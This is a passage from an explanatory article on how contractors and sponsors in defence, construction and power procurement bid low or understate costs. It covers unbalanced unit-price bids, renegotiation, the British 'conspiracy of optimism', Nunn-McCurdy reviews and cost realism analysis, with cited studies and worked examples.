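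Multiyear contracts protect against buy-ins only if the bidders committed to the price during the original competition. The Pentagon may use these contracts once a weapon has matured, but by then the winner usually has no competitor. Multiyear contracts signed at that stage can still reduce costs by giving the contractor steadier work.

### Paying for a second source

The buyer can also qualify a second firm to build the same weapon. That firm first receives small orders without competition, typically for about two years, while it learns to build it. The buyer then makes the two firms compete for each year's order, and the lower bidder usually gets the larger share.

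Splitting production between two firms raises unit costs because each firm gets less practice. On a 90 percent learning curve, unit cost falls by 10 percent each time total output doubles. A firm that builds half the units finishes with a unit cost about 11 percent higher than if it had built them all. On a steeper 80 percent curve, the difference is 25 percent. The buyer gains only if competition saves more than this added cost plus the cost of duplicate tooling and training.

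Early studies compared competitive prices with the prices that a learning curve predicted for a sole supplier. Anton and Yao reviewed these studies in 1990 and found that all but one showed substantial savings, but the studies had left out the cost of setting up a second firm. Washington argued in a later review that the savings disappear once analysts include this cost.

Flynn and Herrin (1990) subtracted the second firm's startup cost from the savings in their study of 12 Navy programs. Net savings were highest, at 16 percent or more, on the Tomahawk missile, a rocket motor and two classes of ship. The ship savings may not be repeatable, because American yards had almost no commercial work at the time and were bidding aggressively. The F/A-18 fighter's engine had the second-lowest savings. Competition on it did not begin until the tenth lot, and General Electric had little reason to give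 Pratt & Whitney good instructions for building it.

The threat of competition alone may save money. Two studies found that sole suppliers' prices were typically below the predicted level just before a competition began. On one version of the Sparrow missile, the original supplier appears to have kept its prices artificially high until a second firm put pressure on it. These cases support the follow-on model's assumption that sole suppliers have room to cut their prices.

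Second sourcing pays most often when the order is large, the learning curve is fairly flat and setting up another production line is cheap. Fewer programs now meet those conditions. The US Army once needed about 600 new tanks a year to maintain its fleet, but it bought only 62 in 1997, the last year it ordered new ones. Splitting production also reduces the reward for designing the best weapon, so the buyer may get more realistic bids but less innovation.

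### Technical data and existing substitutes

A second producer needs the drawings, manufacturing instructions and legal permission to use them. The buyer can obtain these rights most cheaply during the original competition, when a firm that asks too much for them could lose. After the award, the buyer has to negotiate with the winner, the one company that benefits from refusing. The F/A-18 engine showed that rights alone may not be enough, so Dominy and colleagues advise buyers to arrange technical help from the first producer as well.

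Sometimes the buyer can threaten to buy a different product. In December 1993 the Pentagon put the C-17 transport aircraft on two years' probation after cost overruns, delays and poor performance. It also asked industry for an existing aircraft to do part of the C-17's job, and Boeing offered a version of its 747 freighter. The C-17 improved, and the Pentagon approved the remaining 80 aircraft. The final 100 of the original 120 cost $21.8 billion in 1993 dollars, 5 percent below the Air Force's estimate and 17 percent below an independent one.

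Those savings are measured against forecasts made when the program was in trouble, so some of them may reflect pessimistic estimates. The threat to cancel was also unusually credible because the rival aircraft was already flying. A buyer of stealth fighters rarely has a commercial alternative, and an empty threat would give the contractor little reason to lower its price.

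## Unit prices, change orders and renegotiation in construction and power contracts

Unlike the winner of a fighter contract, a road builder usually cannot count on years of follow-on orders without competition. If it bids too low, it has to recover the money from the same job. It may exploit mistakes in the buyer's quantity estimates, charge for changes, or persuade the buyer to renegotiate the whole price.

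### How unit prices can hide the real price of a bid

In a unit-price auction, the buyer's engineers list the items a job needs and estimate the quantity of each. Bidders quote a price per unit for every item. The buyer picks the winner using the estimated quantities but pays it using the actual ones:

score = sum of (bid price × estimated quantity)

payment = sum of (bid price × actual quantity)

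The lowest score wins. A bidder that expects an item to overrun its estimated quantity gains by quoting a high price for it, because that price counts for more in the payment than in the score. The bidder can keep its score down by quoting a low price for an item it expects to underrun. The result is an unbalanced bid, which overprices some items and underprices others relative to their cost.

Suppose the buyer estimates that a job will need 100 units each of items A and B, and every unit costs 10. One bidder studies the plans and correctly expects the job to use 150 units of A and 50 of B, which will cost 2,000. The last column of the table shows what the bidder would receive if it were wrong and the job used 50 units of A and 150 of B, which would also cost 2,000.

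| Prices for A and B | Score | Payment | Payment if the forecast is backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 13 and 1 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 800 |
| 19 and 0.50 | 1,950 | 2,875 | 1,025 |

A bid with prices of 13 and 1 looks 30 percent cheaper than a bid of 10 for each item, but the payments still cover the contractor's full cost of 2,000. Unlike a firm that buys in, this contractor has no loss to recover later.

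The cost to the buyer depends on whether other bidders have also noticed the mistake. If all the rivals quote 10 and 10, the informed bidder can quote 19 and 0.50, win by 50 and make a profit of 875. If every bidder has noticed, competition pushes the score down toward 1,333, the lowest score that still covers the cost (13.33 for A and nothing for B). The buyer then pays 2,000, which is what the work costs. Recorded cost growth would be 50 percent even though the buyer had lost nothing.

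Unbalanced prices can also give the job to a less efficient firm. A contractor with unit costs of 12 could quote 16 for one item and 0 for the other, score 1,600 and beat a more efficient rival that quotes 10 for both. The buyer would then pay 2,400 for work that the rival would have done for 2,000.

### What timber buyers gained from better information

Some of the clearest evidence that bidders skew their unit prices comes from auctions of standing timber. Unlike in procurement, the bidder pays and the highest bid wins. The US Forest Service estimates how much of each species a tract contains, and firms usually send their own surveyors before bidding. Suppose the official estimate is half Douglas fir and half hemlock, but a firm expects 60 percent fir. Bidding $50 per unit for fir and $150 for hemlock gives the same score as bidding $100 for each, but the firm expects to pay an average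 of $90 per unit.

Athey and Levin (2001), in *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions*, compared the bids in 697 auctions in Oregon and Washington with the timber that the winners later cut. The winner had shifted its bid in the profitable direction in 58 percent of the sales. When the official estimate was off by at least 2.5 percentage points, winners made large shifts in the profitable direction in 233 sales and in the unprofitable direction in 138. When the estimate was more accurate, the numbers were 87 and 82.

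Better information is a more likely explanation for these results than loggers destroying low-quality trees of the species they had agreed to pay most for. The second-highest bidders had shifted their bids in the right direction just as often as the winners, even though they did not log the tract.

The government lost little from its mistakes. Winners paid about $3.50 less per thousand board feet than they had bid, on an average bid of $125. But firms also bid more when the official estimate was wrong. An error of 5 percentage points raised the winning bid by about $3.22 and reduced what the government received by about $0.76, a loss too small to distinguish statistically from zero. Competition returned most of the gain to the government, as in the example where every bidder notices the mistake. Sales in this region attracted about five bidders on average, and a buyer with only one or two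 might not do as well.

### What change orders do to bids

*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) found that contractors on California highway paving jobs bid higher when they expected more changes. If most contractors bid low and made up the difference on change orders, as they are reputed to, they would have bid lower on those jobs. Adaptation costs, which are the costs a change creates beyond the work itself, accounted for 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid. They include rescheduling crews and arguing over the price. Contractors' profit markups were much smaller.

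An earlier draft, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2007), explains how the researchers inferred these costs from 1,938 bids on 414 contracts. To improve its chance of winning, a contractor should lower its bid by a dollar for each extra dollar of pure profit it expects to collect after award, and it should raise its bid by a dollar for each dollar it expects the state to deduct for late or poor work. In the draft's estimates, bids rose by $7.36 for each dollar of deductions, which implies $6.36 of other costs. Bids also rose by $0.96 for each dollar the state later paid for extra work.

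A difficult job may have both higher costs and more changes, which would make the changes look more expensive than they are. Some state engineers order more changes than others, so the researchers addressed this problem by using the identity of the engineer supervising each job, and got similar results. The method works only if the state does not assign particular engineers to the hardest jobs.

California's contractors also unbalanced their bids, but only slightly. In the draft's example, a contractor expects the job to need 5,000 tons more asphalt and 3,000 square yards less sidewalk than the state estimated. By raising its asphalt price from $25.00 to $26.60 and cutting its sidewalk price from $9 to $5, it could collect another $20,000 without changing its total bid of $715,250. In practice, a 10 percent overrun on an item was associated with a unit price only about 0.25 percent higher.

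Vermont's records suggest that unbalanced bidding matters more. *Strategic Bidding and Contract Renegotiation* (Jung, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2016) examined more than 50,000 item prices on 312 state construction projects from 2004 to 2009. Change orders affected 82 percent of the projects. On those projects, the average winning bid was 2.3 percent below the state engineers' estimate, but the average final payment was 5.6 percent above it.

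At the median, contractors' markups were 7 to 9 percent higher on items whose quantities the state later increased, and contractors charged less for other items to keep their total bids competitive. For whole projects, the difference in markups was 3 to 4 percent. Some items were much more likely to change than others. The state revised concrete quantities 30 percent of the time, for example, but never revised quantities for the removal of structures, so an experienced contractor would know which items to mark up more.

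Unlike the California researchers, Jung and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in contractors' costs on Vermont projects with changes. They do not rule out adaptation costs, but any such costs were too small to detect. The two studies also used different methods. The California researchers assumed that bidders could foresee the actual quantities, while the Vermont researchers assumed that bidders relied on how often each item had changed in the past. Neither team had contractors' cost records for each job, so both inferred costs and markups from bids.

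Texas provides a rough test because it sharply reduced its spending on change orders starting in the mid-2000s. De Silva, Dunne and colleagues (2015) estimate that project changes raised bidders' costs by 4 to 6 percent before the new policy and by about 1 percent afterward. This supports the view that changes are expensive for contractors and that buyers can avoid some of the cost, but it does not show whether Texas went without some worthwhile changes.

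Many changes begin with the buyer's mistakes, which would cause overruns even if every bidder were honest. On Boston's Big Dig, which put a highway under the city, about 12,000 changes to more than 150 contracts led to $1.6 billion in cost overruns. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2006), another draft of the California study, reports that the designers had used maps that left out a sports arena and showed clear ground where the contractor was supposed to lay utility lines.

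### Unbalanced prices as insurance

A bidder may also unbalance its prices to protect itself from risk. Suppose a job will use 100 units of item A and, with equal probability, either 50 or 150 units of item B. Each unit costs 10, and the contractor needs 200 to cover its overhead and profit. If it charges 11 for both items, it will receive either 150 or 250 above the cost of the work. If it charges 12 for A and 10 for B, it will receive 200 above cost in either case. Both bids have a score of 2,200, and the buyer pays the same on average for each.

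Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2023), in *Scaling Auctions as Insurance* (a scaling auction is a unit-price auction), found behavior consistent with this on bridge projects in Massachusetts. Their earlier draft (2019) describes 440 projects from 1998 to 2015, with 2,883 bids from 116 firms. Most of the firms were small, private family businesses that could struggle to absorb the loss from one bad job. The median project had 67 types of item.

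The firms charged more for items that later overran, and this pattern was strongest among the winners. But they charged less for items whose quantities were hard to predict. They also rarely quoted prices near zero, although a bidder that cared only about average profit would do so for most items. The California researchers thought that contractors avoided such prices because the state might reject the bid. That explanation does not fit Massachusetts, which had never imposed a significant penalty for near-zero prices, so risk aversion is more plausible there.

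The researchers then simulated what would happen if the state asked for fixed-price bids instead. Contractors would raise their bids to cover the risk of needing extra materials. For the median auction, the state's spending would rise by 42 percent, according to the researchers' summary, *The case for scaling auctions when spending on infrastructure* (Microeconomic Insights). The increase would be 96 percent if the same firms kept bidding, but fixed-price bidding would drive out some of the less efficient and more cautious firms.

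Under unit prices, a contractor may deliberately use more of the items it has overpriced. Fixed prices remove this incentive, an advantage that the main simulation leaves out. The researchers tested the extreme case by assuming that contractors had caused every profitable overrun themselves. Under that assumption, the estimated extra cost of fixed prices fell by only about 30 percent.

These figures come from a model, and Massachusetts did not make the switch for its bridges. The 2019 draft put the median increase at 85 percent, so the size of the effect depends on how the researchers build the model. The direction of the effect is more convincing for standard bridge work, where a state official on site must approve every change in quantity. Boston's transit authority moved from unit prices to fixed prices in the mid-2000s, largely because subway work is harder to specify in advance and the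 contractor has more say in what it uses.

The simulations also suggest that better quantity estimates might not save the state money. If the state could remove all uncertainty about quantities while bidders' forecasts stayed the same, its spending on the median auction would fall by 14.5 percent, because contractors would no longer charge for the risk. But perfect estimates would also make bidders' forecasts perfect, so bidders would stop making mistakes that had saved the state money, such as charging too little for an item that later overran. With both effects included, spending would rise by nearly 2 percent.

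Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora (2024), in *Optimal Scaling Auctions*, go further and argue that buyers should allow unbalanced bids. In their theoretical model, bidders who dislike risk unbalance their prices even when they know no more than the buyer, and the buyer pays less as a result. The model assumes that contractors differ in their fixed costs but all pay the same for each unit of work, and that contractors cannot influence the quantities. It therefore leaves out some of the ways unbalanced bids can harm a buyer.

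In the same model, unit prices are better than fixed prices when the costs that vary with quantity are large compared with the contractor's fixed costs. Florida's transportation department follows a roughly similar rule, recommending fixed prices for simple jobs such as sidewalks and fencing, and unit prices for urban reconstruction and repairs to movable bridges. In theory, it would be better still to combine the two, with each bidder naming a fixed sum for its overhead and profit as well as unit prices for the work. Bidders would then no longer need to load their profit onto items whose quantities might change.

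### Bidding low and reopening the whole price

Indian power contracts give a contractor more to gain from renegotiation. From the 2000s, state utilities auctioned 25-year contracts to supply electricity, and private firms built the plants at an average cost of $553 million each. The lowest bidder won. The main risk was the price of coal, which nobody could know 25 years ahead. Bidders could protect themselves completely by indexing their energy charges to that price, so that the utility would pay more if coal became more expensive.

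Many firms chose not to tie their prices to the cost of coal. Ryan (2019), in *Contract Enforcement and Productive Efficiency*, argues that some left themselves exposed to rising coal costs on purpose. The auctions compared the present value of each bidder's prices over the whole contract, so a firm could improve its score by offering low prices for the later years. For example, if a plant's coal costs 50 per unit of electricity and rises by 3 percent a year, it will cost about 90 after 20 years. A firm that offers a flat charge of 50 looks much cheaper than one that asks to pass on the increase. If coal then becomes expensive, the first firm can credibly threaten to abandon the plant unless the regulator raises its price.

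Half of the winners whose outcomes Ryan could trace later petitioned the regulator to change their contracts. About a third of the petitioners obtained a formal change, or roughly one in six of the traced winners. Firms were much more likely to petition after a jump in coal prices, especially if they used imported coal. This alone does not show that the firms had planned to renegotiate, because an honest firm that had underestimated coal prices would also ask for help.

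Comparing firms with different political influence gives better evidence of intent. Ryan counted firms as politically connected if they had received free coal-mining rights in an unrelated scandal known as "coalgate". These firms indexed less of their bids to coal prices than other firms did, even when the total value of the bids was the same. Connected firms had no obvious reason to be more optimistic about coal prices, but they could expect more from a renegotiation. Ryan also tested in several ways whether they indexed less because free coal reduced their need for protection against its price, and rejected that explanation.

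He then used a model to estimate each firm's production costs and how much it expected to gain from renegotiation. Winning bids were about 3 percent below production cost but 18 percent above the firm's apparent cost, which is production cost minus the expected gain. If production costs 100, the winner therefore bids about 97 and behaves as if renegotiation were worth roughly 18. As in the weapons example, expected later profit lowers the opening bid, but here the firm can make renegotiation more likely by the way it writes its bid.

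In a simulation without renegotiation, winning bids rose by 9 percent, to about 13 percent above production costs. But production costs fell by nearly 10 percent, because contracts went to firms that could generate power cheaply instead of firms that expected more from renegotiation. The estimates depend on the model, since no regulator recorded what firms expected to gain from renegotiating. They also assume that a government can refuse every request to renegotiate, which is hard to believe when the alternative is a large, idle power plant.

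Renegotiation is common in other industries too. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), J. Luis Guasch examined more than 1,000 Latin American concessions, which are contracts to run a public service and collect revenue from it. The parties had renegotiated about 30 percent of them, including more than half of those in transport and about three-quarters of those in water. Renegotiation came after just over two years on average. Such early renegotiation is consistent with deliberately low bids, but an economic crisis or a change of government could also lead to it.

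### What buyers have tried

The most obvious remedy for unbalanced bids is to estimate quantities more accurately. If the buyer in the first example had estimated 150 units of A and 50 of B, a bid of 13 for A and 1 for B would have scored 2,000 and gained the bidder nothing. But the timber sales and the Massachusetts simulations suggest that removing unbalanced bids would save little where competition is strong. Careful design is easier to justify when it prevents disruptive changes like those on the Big Dig.

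A buyer can also help all bidders learn more about a job. Indiana lets them ask questions anonymously and publishes the answers. Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora cite a 2023 study by Fok that estimated that preventing bidders from gathering information would raise Indiana's costs by 1.62 percent, or about $37,000 per project. Shared answers should also make it harder for one bidder to profit from a mistake that nobody else has noticed.

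Many buyers reserve the right to reject materially unbalanced bids, but they differ in how strictly they enforce it. In California, 4 percent of paving contracts did not go to the lowest bidder, and people in the industry told researchers that unbalanced prices were the most likely reason. Massachusetts has never successfully enforced the same right, even though most bids there break the rule that should trigger rejection. A 2017 proposal to set a minimum price for each item failed after bidders protested.

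A rule that most bidders break does little to help officials identify dangerous bids, and it penalizes contractors who are only protecting themselves from risk. From 1993, the Forest Service instead capped the ratio of a firm's bid to the minimum price for any one species at twice the ratio for the whole tract. This lets bidders insure themselves to some extent but rules out the most extreme bids.

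California also lets either side reopen a unit price when the quantity differs from the estimate by 25 percent or more. In the first example, item A overran by 50 percent. If the state's engineer cut the price from 13 to 10 for the 25 units beyond the limit, the contractor would receive 1,925 and lose 75. A bidder that expected this would have less reason to quote 13. But both sides then have to argue about a fair price, which is one source of the adaptation costs found in California.

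Price indexing deals with a different risk, that of rising commodity prices. Massachusetts automatically adjusts what it pays for commodities such as steel and gasoline when market prices move beyond a set threshold, typically 5 percent. In Vermont, where rising oil prices triggered extra payments, contractors submitted lower bids on projects that later received larger payments. The buyer takes on the risk but avoids paying every contractor a premium to bear it.

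India's experience suggests that optional indexing is not enough, because the firms most likely to renegotiate can decline it. Indexing every bid to the price of coal in the same way would remove the advantage of promising an unrealistically low energy price for the distant future, although a well-connected firm might still find another reason to ask for more money.

California requires the engineer in charge to issue an approved change order before the state pays for changed work, according to *Chapter 3* of the manual of Caltrans, the state transportation department. The state may then pay the contractor's original unit prices, a newly agreed price or an amount based on the contractor's recorded costs. Detailed prices in the original bid make it easier to value changes. *We should know how much transit components cost*, from the Institute for Progress, a policy group, recommends that bidders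 on American rail projects itemize their costs, because fixed-price bids hide what each part of the work costs when plans change.

A ban on renegotiation can be expensive when contractors face risks they cannot control. In the Massachusetts simulations, fixed prices raised the state's spending by 42 percent without renegotiation, but by only 8.5 percent if the two sides could renegotiate with equal bargaining power. Strict enforcement looked better in India partly because bidders could have avoided the coal risk by indexing their prices. A firm that declined that protection has a weaker claim to a higher price than a bridge contractor that finds rotten steel nobody could have seen before work began.

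## How buyers encourage optimistic bids

Most remedies for low bids depend on the buyer wanting to know the true cost. But the officials who run a competition may prefer a low figure, because they have to secure funding before they can award a contract, and a realistic price may lose them the project.

Suppose an army and a navy each propose a program that will cost 100, and their ministry has 150 to spend. If both state the true cost, the ministry can afford only one, so each has an even chance. If the army states 70 and the navy states 100, the ministry can still afford only one and picks the army's because it appears cheaper. If both state 70, the ministry approves both and commits itself to spending 200. The army therefore does better by understating its cost, whatever the navy does.

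Cancellation would have to be likely to change this. Suppose the ministry cancels a fraction q of understated programs when their real cost emerges, and their sponsors face no other penalty. If the navy is honest, the army keeps its program with probability 1 − q if it understates and one-half if it is honest, so honesty is the better choice only if q is above one-half. If the navy understates, honesty is never the better choice for the army. The UK Ministry of Defence cancels fewer than 5 percent of its projects after their first approval, according to the independent *Review of Acquisition for the Secretary of State for Defence* (2009) by Bernard Gray, who later ran British defense procurement.

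### From the first estimate to the matching bid

The process begins with a sponsor, the official or branch of the armed forces that wants the project and argues for it. The sponsor needs a cost figure before anyone has designed the equipment. An honest estimate at this stage might range from 70 to 140, so the sponsor can choose 70 without saying anything provably false. The sponsor also has reason to ask for the most advanced equipment it can, because it doubts there will be money for upgrades later. Gray heard one technology described as "just within the laws of physics".

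Approvers could challenge the figure, but Gray found that the ministry sometimes left independent estimates out of its plans. The officers who were supposed to restrain the army, navy and air force came from those services and depended on them for promotion. Approvers also tended to consider each project in isolation, and they nearly always concluded that the forces would be better off with it.

Once the ministry approves 70, that figure becomes the budget, and contractors try to find out what it is. Sir Raymond Lygo, a former chief executive of the arms company BAE Systems, publicly admitted that industry works out the ministry's budget and bids that amount, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *It is broke — and it's time to fix it* (2023). The firms expected to make their profit as the work went on.

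A firm that expects the job to cost 100 has little reason to say so, even if it has no rival. A bid of 100 would force the sponsor to ask for more money and might end the program, while a bid of 70 lets it continue. Francis Tusa, a defense journalist, told the committee about a BAE briefing in 2000 on a plan to build two aircraft carriers for £2.8 billion. The company's representative reportedly said this was impossible but was what the customer wanted to hear. Tusa was recalling the conversation 23 years later. Executives from BAE and Lockheed Martin UK denied that their firms bid this way now, though they would have had little reason to admit it to Parliament if they did.

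The sponsor's officials who then judge the bid have a reason to sign, because rejecting 70 as unrealistic would discredit their own estimate. The shortage of money causes problems again after the award. Gray found that the ministry's procurement organization began each year with plans for about 10 percent more activity than it could afford, so it had to ask contractors to slow down. This weakened the ministry's bargaining position and gave industry what he called a "golden opportunity" to revisit prices it disliked and hide its own failures.

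The people who approve a project have often left by the time its true costs emerge. Those in charge of major British defense projects typically changed posts every two or three years, according to *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013), by the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending. Ministers have left even sooner; the House of Commons Defence Committee counted nine ministers for defense procurement in the seven years from July 2016, with an average tenure of nine months. The National Audit Office also found that contractors faced low penalties for optimistic bids compared with the profits they could make.

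### The "conspiracy of optimism" in British defense

People in British defense call this pattern the "conspiracy of optimism". Gardener and Moffat (2008), in *Changing behaviours in defence acquisition*, studied it with game theory and workshops, and identified it as an important factor in the way many projects begin. The name is slightly misleading because nobody has to conspire. In the army and navy example, each service understates its cost without consulting the other. Gray also blamed the incentives, and considered the individuals principled.

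Consultants from the firm L.E.K. worked with officials to measure the results using the ministry's own data. Of about 150 programs with significant records, the team concentrated on just over 40 with the most complete ones. On average, these programs cost 40 percent (about £300 million) more than the ministry first expected and took 80 percent (about five years) longer. The table shows when the growth occurred, with each first estimate set at 100.

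| Time of estimate | Unit cost | Time until entry into service |
|---|---|---|
| First approval | 100 | 100 |
| Main approval, before manufacture | 127 | 154 |
| Latest forecast or actual result | 142 | 181 |

About two-thirds of each increase came before the main approval. Low bids for the later manufacturing contracts cannot have caused that part, although firms hoping to win those contracts may have influenced the early estimates. After the main approval, average costs rose a further 22 percent on projects worth more than £400 million and hardly at all on smaller ones. Delays were similar for projects of all sizes, which fits Gray's argument that the ministry slowed all its programs to stay within its annual budgets.

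The sample was not random, and the number of programs behind each figure in the table varies from 28 to 91. The data also measure only how much costs grew. To explain why they grew, Gray relied on interviews and on an analysis of incentives much like the example above.

By 2023 the ministry reported better results. Of the 44 largest programs that had entered service since 2017, 73 percent met their "P50" cost estimate, which a project has an even chance of meeting, and 52 percent met their P50 schedule. About half the programs should meet unbiased estimates, so taken alone these figures suggest realistic schedules and slightly cautious cost estimates. But they leave out programs that had not yet entered service, such as the long-delayed Ajax armored vehicle, and they do not show by how much the other programs missed their estimates.

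The size of cost errors matters because costs can exceed an estimate by much more than they can fall below it. Suppose a project is equally likely to cost 80, 90, 100, 130 or 200. The middle figure is 100, but the average is 120. A ministry that sets aside 100 for each of ten such projects should expect to overspend by 200 in total, even though most of them will cost 100 or less.

The Defence Committee recommended moving to P75 estimates, which a project has a three-in-four chance of meeting. Gray had wanted the ministry to go further and budget for projects at the 90th percentile until their main approval. In the example, setting aside 130 for each project would more than cover the average. However, a sponsor could get around either rule by understating the uncertainty. If it claimed that the cost would certainly fall between 90 and 110, even its P90 estimate would be below 110.

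Official reports describe similar problems in civilian projects. The UK government's *Value for money study* (2025) says "perverse incentives" push very large projects into delivery before they are ready. The National Audit Office's *Governance and decision-making on mega-projects* (2025) reports significant cost increases in some cases where the government set budgets and timetables before it understood the work.

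High Speed 2, a railway under construction between London and Birmingham, is the most prominent example. According to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable*, four reviews from 2019 to 2026 found that the railway's early estimates were too low and that deadlines took priority over cost control. Mark Wild, the railway's chief executive, told a House of Commons committee that the usual techniques for detecting optimism bias had failed.

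The National Audit Office's *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan*, published on November 25, 2026, concluded that a year of work on the ministry's new ten-year plan had produced better cost estimates, but the ministry's plans still exceed its budget. The work took longer than intended because the government struggled to reconcile rising costs with the budget, and the plan did not settle how the ministry would handle future cost pressures. Aviation Week's *UK Defense Plans Lack Detail After 2030, Auditors Warn* reports that the auditors warned of a "bow wave" of spending after 2030. Gray used the same term in 2009 for costs that the ministry had pushed into later years.

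### Whether infrastructure sponsors lie

Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl made the best-known case that sponsors understate costs on purpose. Projects in their international sample cost an average of 28 percent more than forecast at the time of the decision to build. The average overrun was 45 percent for rail projects, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads.

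They reached their conclusion mainly by elimination. They argued that sincere optimists would have learned from experience, and that poor data and methods should have made forecasts too high about as often as too low. That left the interests of the people who wanted the projects built as the explanation. They also cited interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which American planners and consultants said they had altered forecasts to satisfy their superiors.

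Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction, disputed this reasoning in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018). They objected to measuring overruns from the decision to build, when a project may barely be designed. Much of the later increase comes from changes in scope, so the forecast and the final cost may be for different projects. They also argued that forecasters' intentions cannot be inferred from a pattern of overruns.

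Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018) that the decision to build is the right baseline for judging whether decision-makers had good information. Suppose a government approves a railway at 100, awards the contracts at 130 and ends up paying 140. The overrun is 40 percent from approval, which is the relevant figure for judging the sponsor, and about 8 percent from the award, which is better for judging what happened under the contract. A study that starts at the award leaves out the period when the sponsor has the most reason to understate the cost.

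A change in scope doesn't show whether the original estimate was honest either. A sponsor might leave a station out of its plans because nobody expects to need it, or because it knows the city will insist on one after work begins. Both would be recorded as changes in scope. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what the sponsor expected when it made the plans.

Flyvbjerg's argument by elimination also leaves out the selection effect that Eliasson and Fosgerau identified, which produces overruns even when every forecaster is honest. The interviews are better evidence of intent, because people described what they themselves had done. They establish that some forecasters lied but cannot show how much of the 28 percent overrun lying caused. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui are therefore right that the statistics do not prove deception, but their own evidence does not rule it out.

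### When the buyer has to enforce the remedy

A remedy often fails if the official who applies it also benefits from the low figure. The American rules on buying in, for example, rely on contracting officers to stop a firm from recovering its losses. Independent estimates and forecasts based on similar past projects can expose an unrealistic bid, but only if the buyer has to use them.

Haste can also prevent a buyer from checking bids. The National Audit Office found that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions launched a national employment scheme, the Work Programme, within 12 months, although similar schemes had taken four years. The department had no time for a pilot, so it had no data to test whether contractors' bids were realistic.

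Gray thought that buyers' frequent changes to specifications made "a mockery" of even competitively agreed fixed prices. Still, his figures suggest that firm prices, which do not adjust for inflation, offered some protection against cost growth. Costs rose by about 4 percent after the main approval on 23 firm-price programs, compared with 36 percent on five programs where the buyer and contractor shared overruns. The ministry may have used firm prices for easier work, and five programs are too few to support a strong conclusion.

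### Separating the sponsor from the approver

One answer is to give the decision to people who do not want the equipment for themselves. Gray proposed a small committee of senior officials and military chiefs that would have to produce an affordable equipment plan. The ministry's main board could accept or reject the plan only as a whole, so that no service could rescue a favorite project. An outside accounting firm would audit the costs. He also wanted a clearer division between the officials who specify equipment and the organization that buys it.

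The evidence for this kind of separation is encouraging but limited. Britain had a more independent procurement agency from the late 1990s until 2007, and Gray found that programs run under that period's reforms performed significantly better than earlier ones. But those reforms changed several things at once, and newer programs had had less time to run into problems. In Gray's data, programs less than half complete had much less cost growth than nearly finished ones.

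France also gives its procurement agency more power. The agency helps define what the forces need, and a minister must approve any major change to a requirement. The Defence Committee thought this often let France buy faster and more efficiently, but French officials had told Gray's team in 2009 that they faced almost identical problems.

The UK government has since adopted a version of this separation for its largest projects. The ICE's *How to make better decisions infra mega projects* says an independent assurer must approve a range of possible costs. A range makes it harder for one early low figure to become the budget. But only three of more than 200 major government projects qualify for the new rules, according to Civil Service World's *MPs voice fears over ‘mega project’ governance plans*. One is High Speed 2, which is already well under way.

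### Forcing a review when costs rise

The American Nunn-McCurdy law, first passed in 1982, requires the Defense Department to respond when a major weapon becomes much more expensive. In 2024, the department had to notify Congress if unit cost rose 15 percent above the current baseline or 30 percent above the original one. A rise of 25 percent above the current baseline or 50 percent above the original counted as a critical breach. Since 2009, the department has had to cancel a program after a critical breach unless the defense secretary certifies, among other things, that the program is essential, that no cheaper alternative would do and that the new cost estimate is reasonable.

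The law has exposed many overruns but ended few programs. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office counted 74 breaches by 47 programs since 1997. The Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter was one of the few programs canceled, in 2008. In 2024 the Pentagon allowed the Sentinel nuclear missile to continue after its estimated cost rose 81 percent to about $141 billion, although it withdrew the program's approval for full development and ordered a restructuring.

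Little evidence suggests that the original law made first estimates more honest. RAND found that development costs grew by similar amounts in each decade from the 1970s to the 1990s, although the law took effect partway through that period. Congress has since made the law stricter, so this is weaker evidence about the current version.

A sponsor can also stay below the critical thresholds by raising its estimate in steps. If a weapon costs 100 per unit and its sponsor first states 70, the full increase is 43 percent, below the 50 percent limit for the original baseline. Resetting the current baseline to 85 partway through would keep each step below the 25 percent limit for that baseline. Congress would still learn of the lesser breaches, but the sponsor would avoid the threat of cancellation. The law also measures growth only from a program's formal baseline, so it misses growth in the earliest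 estimates, which accounted for most of the increase in Gray's British data.

Reviews also tend to come too late for cancellation to make sense. Suppose a weapon is worth 90 to the buyer and will cost 100, but the sponsor gets it approved at 70. If the true cost emerges after the buyer has spent 40, finishing the weapon will cost another 60, so it is worth continuing even though the buyer should never have started. High Speed 2 is a more extreme case. According to the ICE's *What went wrong on HS2*, canceling the railway and restoring the land would cost £33 billion to £58 billion, while finishing it would cost £46.8 billion to £61.7 billion from October 2025. A forced review is a more credible threat if it comes before the buyer signs the main contracts.

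## Checking bids against the buyer's own cost estimate

To catch a low figure before signing, a buyer can make its own cost estimate. US federal buyers must do this for every bidder when they plan to award a cost-plus contract. In this procedure, called cost realism analysis, the buyer replaces the bidder's stated cost with its own estimate of what that bidder's approach will probably cost.

### Comparing bidders on probable cost

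Under the rules in *FAR Overhaul*, evaluators check whether each figure in a bid, such as labor hours, wage rates and materials, is realistic for the work and fits the methods in the bidder's technical proposal. They can compare the figures with the firm's past costs, rival bids and the government's own estimate. They then raise or lower any unrealistic figures, and officials must use the new total, called the probable cost, to decide which offer is the best value.

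Suppose X bids 700 and Y bids 800. X's last similar job took 50% more engineering than X now proposes, and X has allowed for only one round of tests on a design that will need two. Y's bid has similar but smaller omissions.

| Part of the work | X's bid | X's probable cost | Y's bid | Y's probable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 400 | 600 | 450 | 500 |
| Materials | 200 | 200 | 250 | 250 |
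| Testing | 100 | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 700 | 1,000 | 800 | 900 |

If the two offers are otherwise equally good, Y wins, and the buyer saves 100 by choosing the higher bid.

This works only if the evaluators find most of what is missing. Suppose Y had honestly bid 900, and the evaluators could justify adding only 180 to X's bid. X would win with a probable cost of 880, although its work would cost 100 more than Y's. X also risks little by underbidding, because the worst it should expect is a correction to 1,000, which is what it would have bid honestly.

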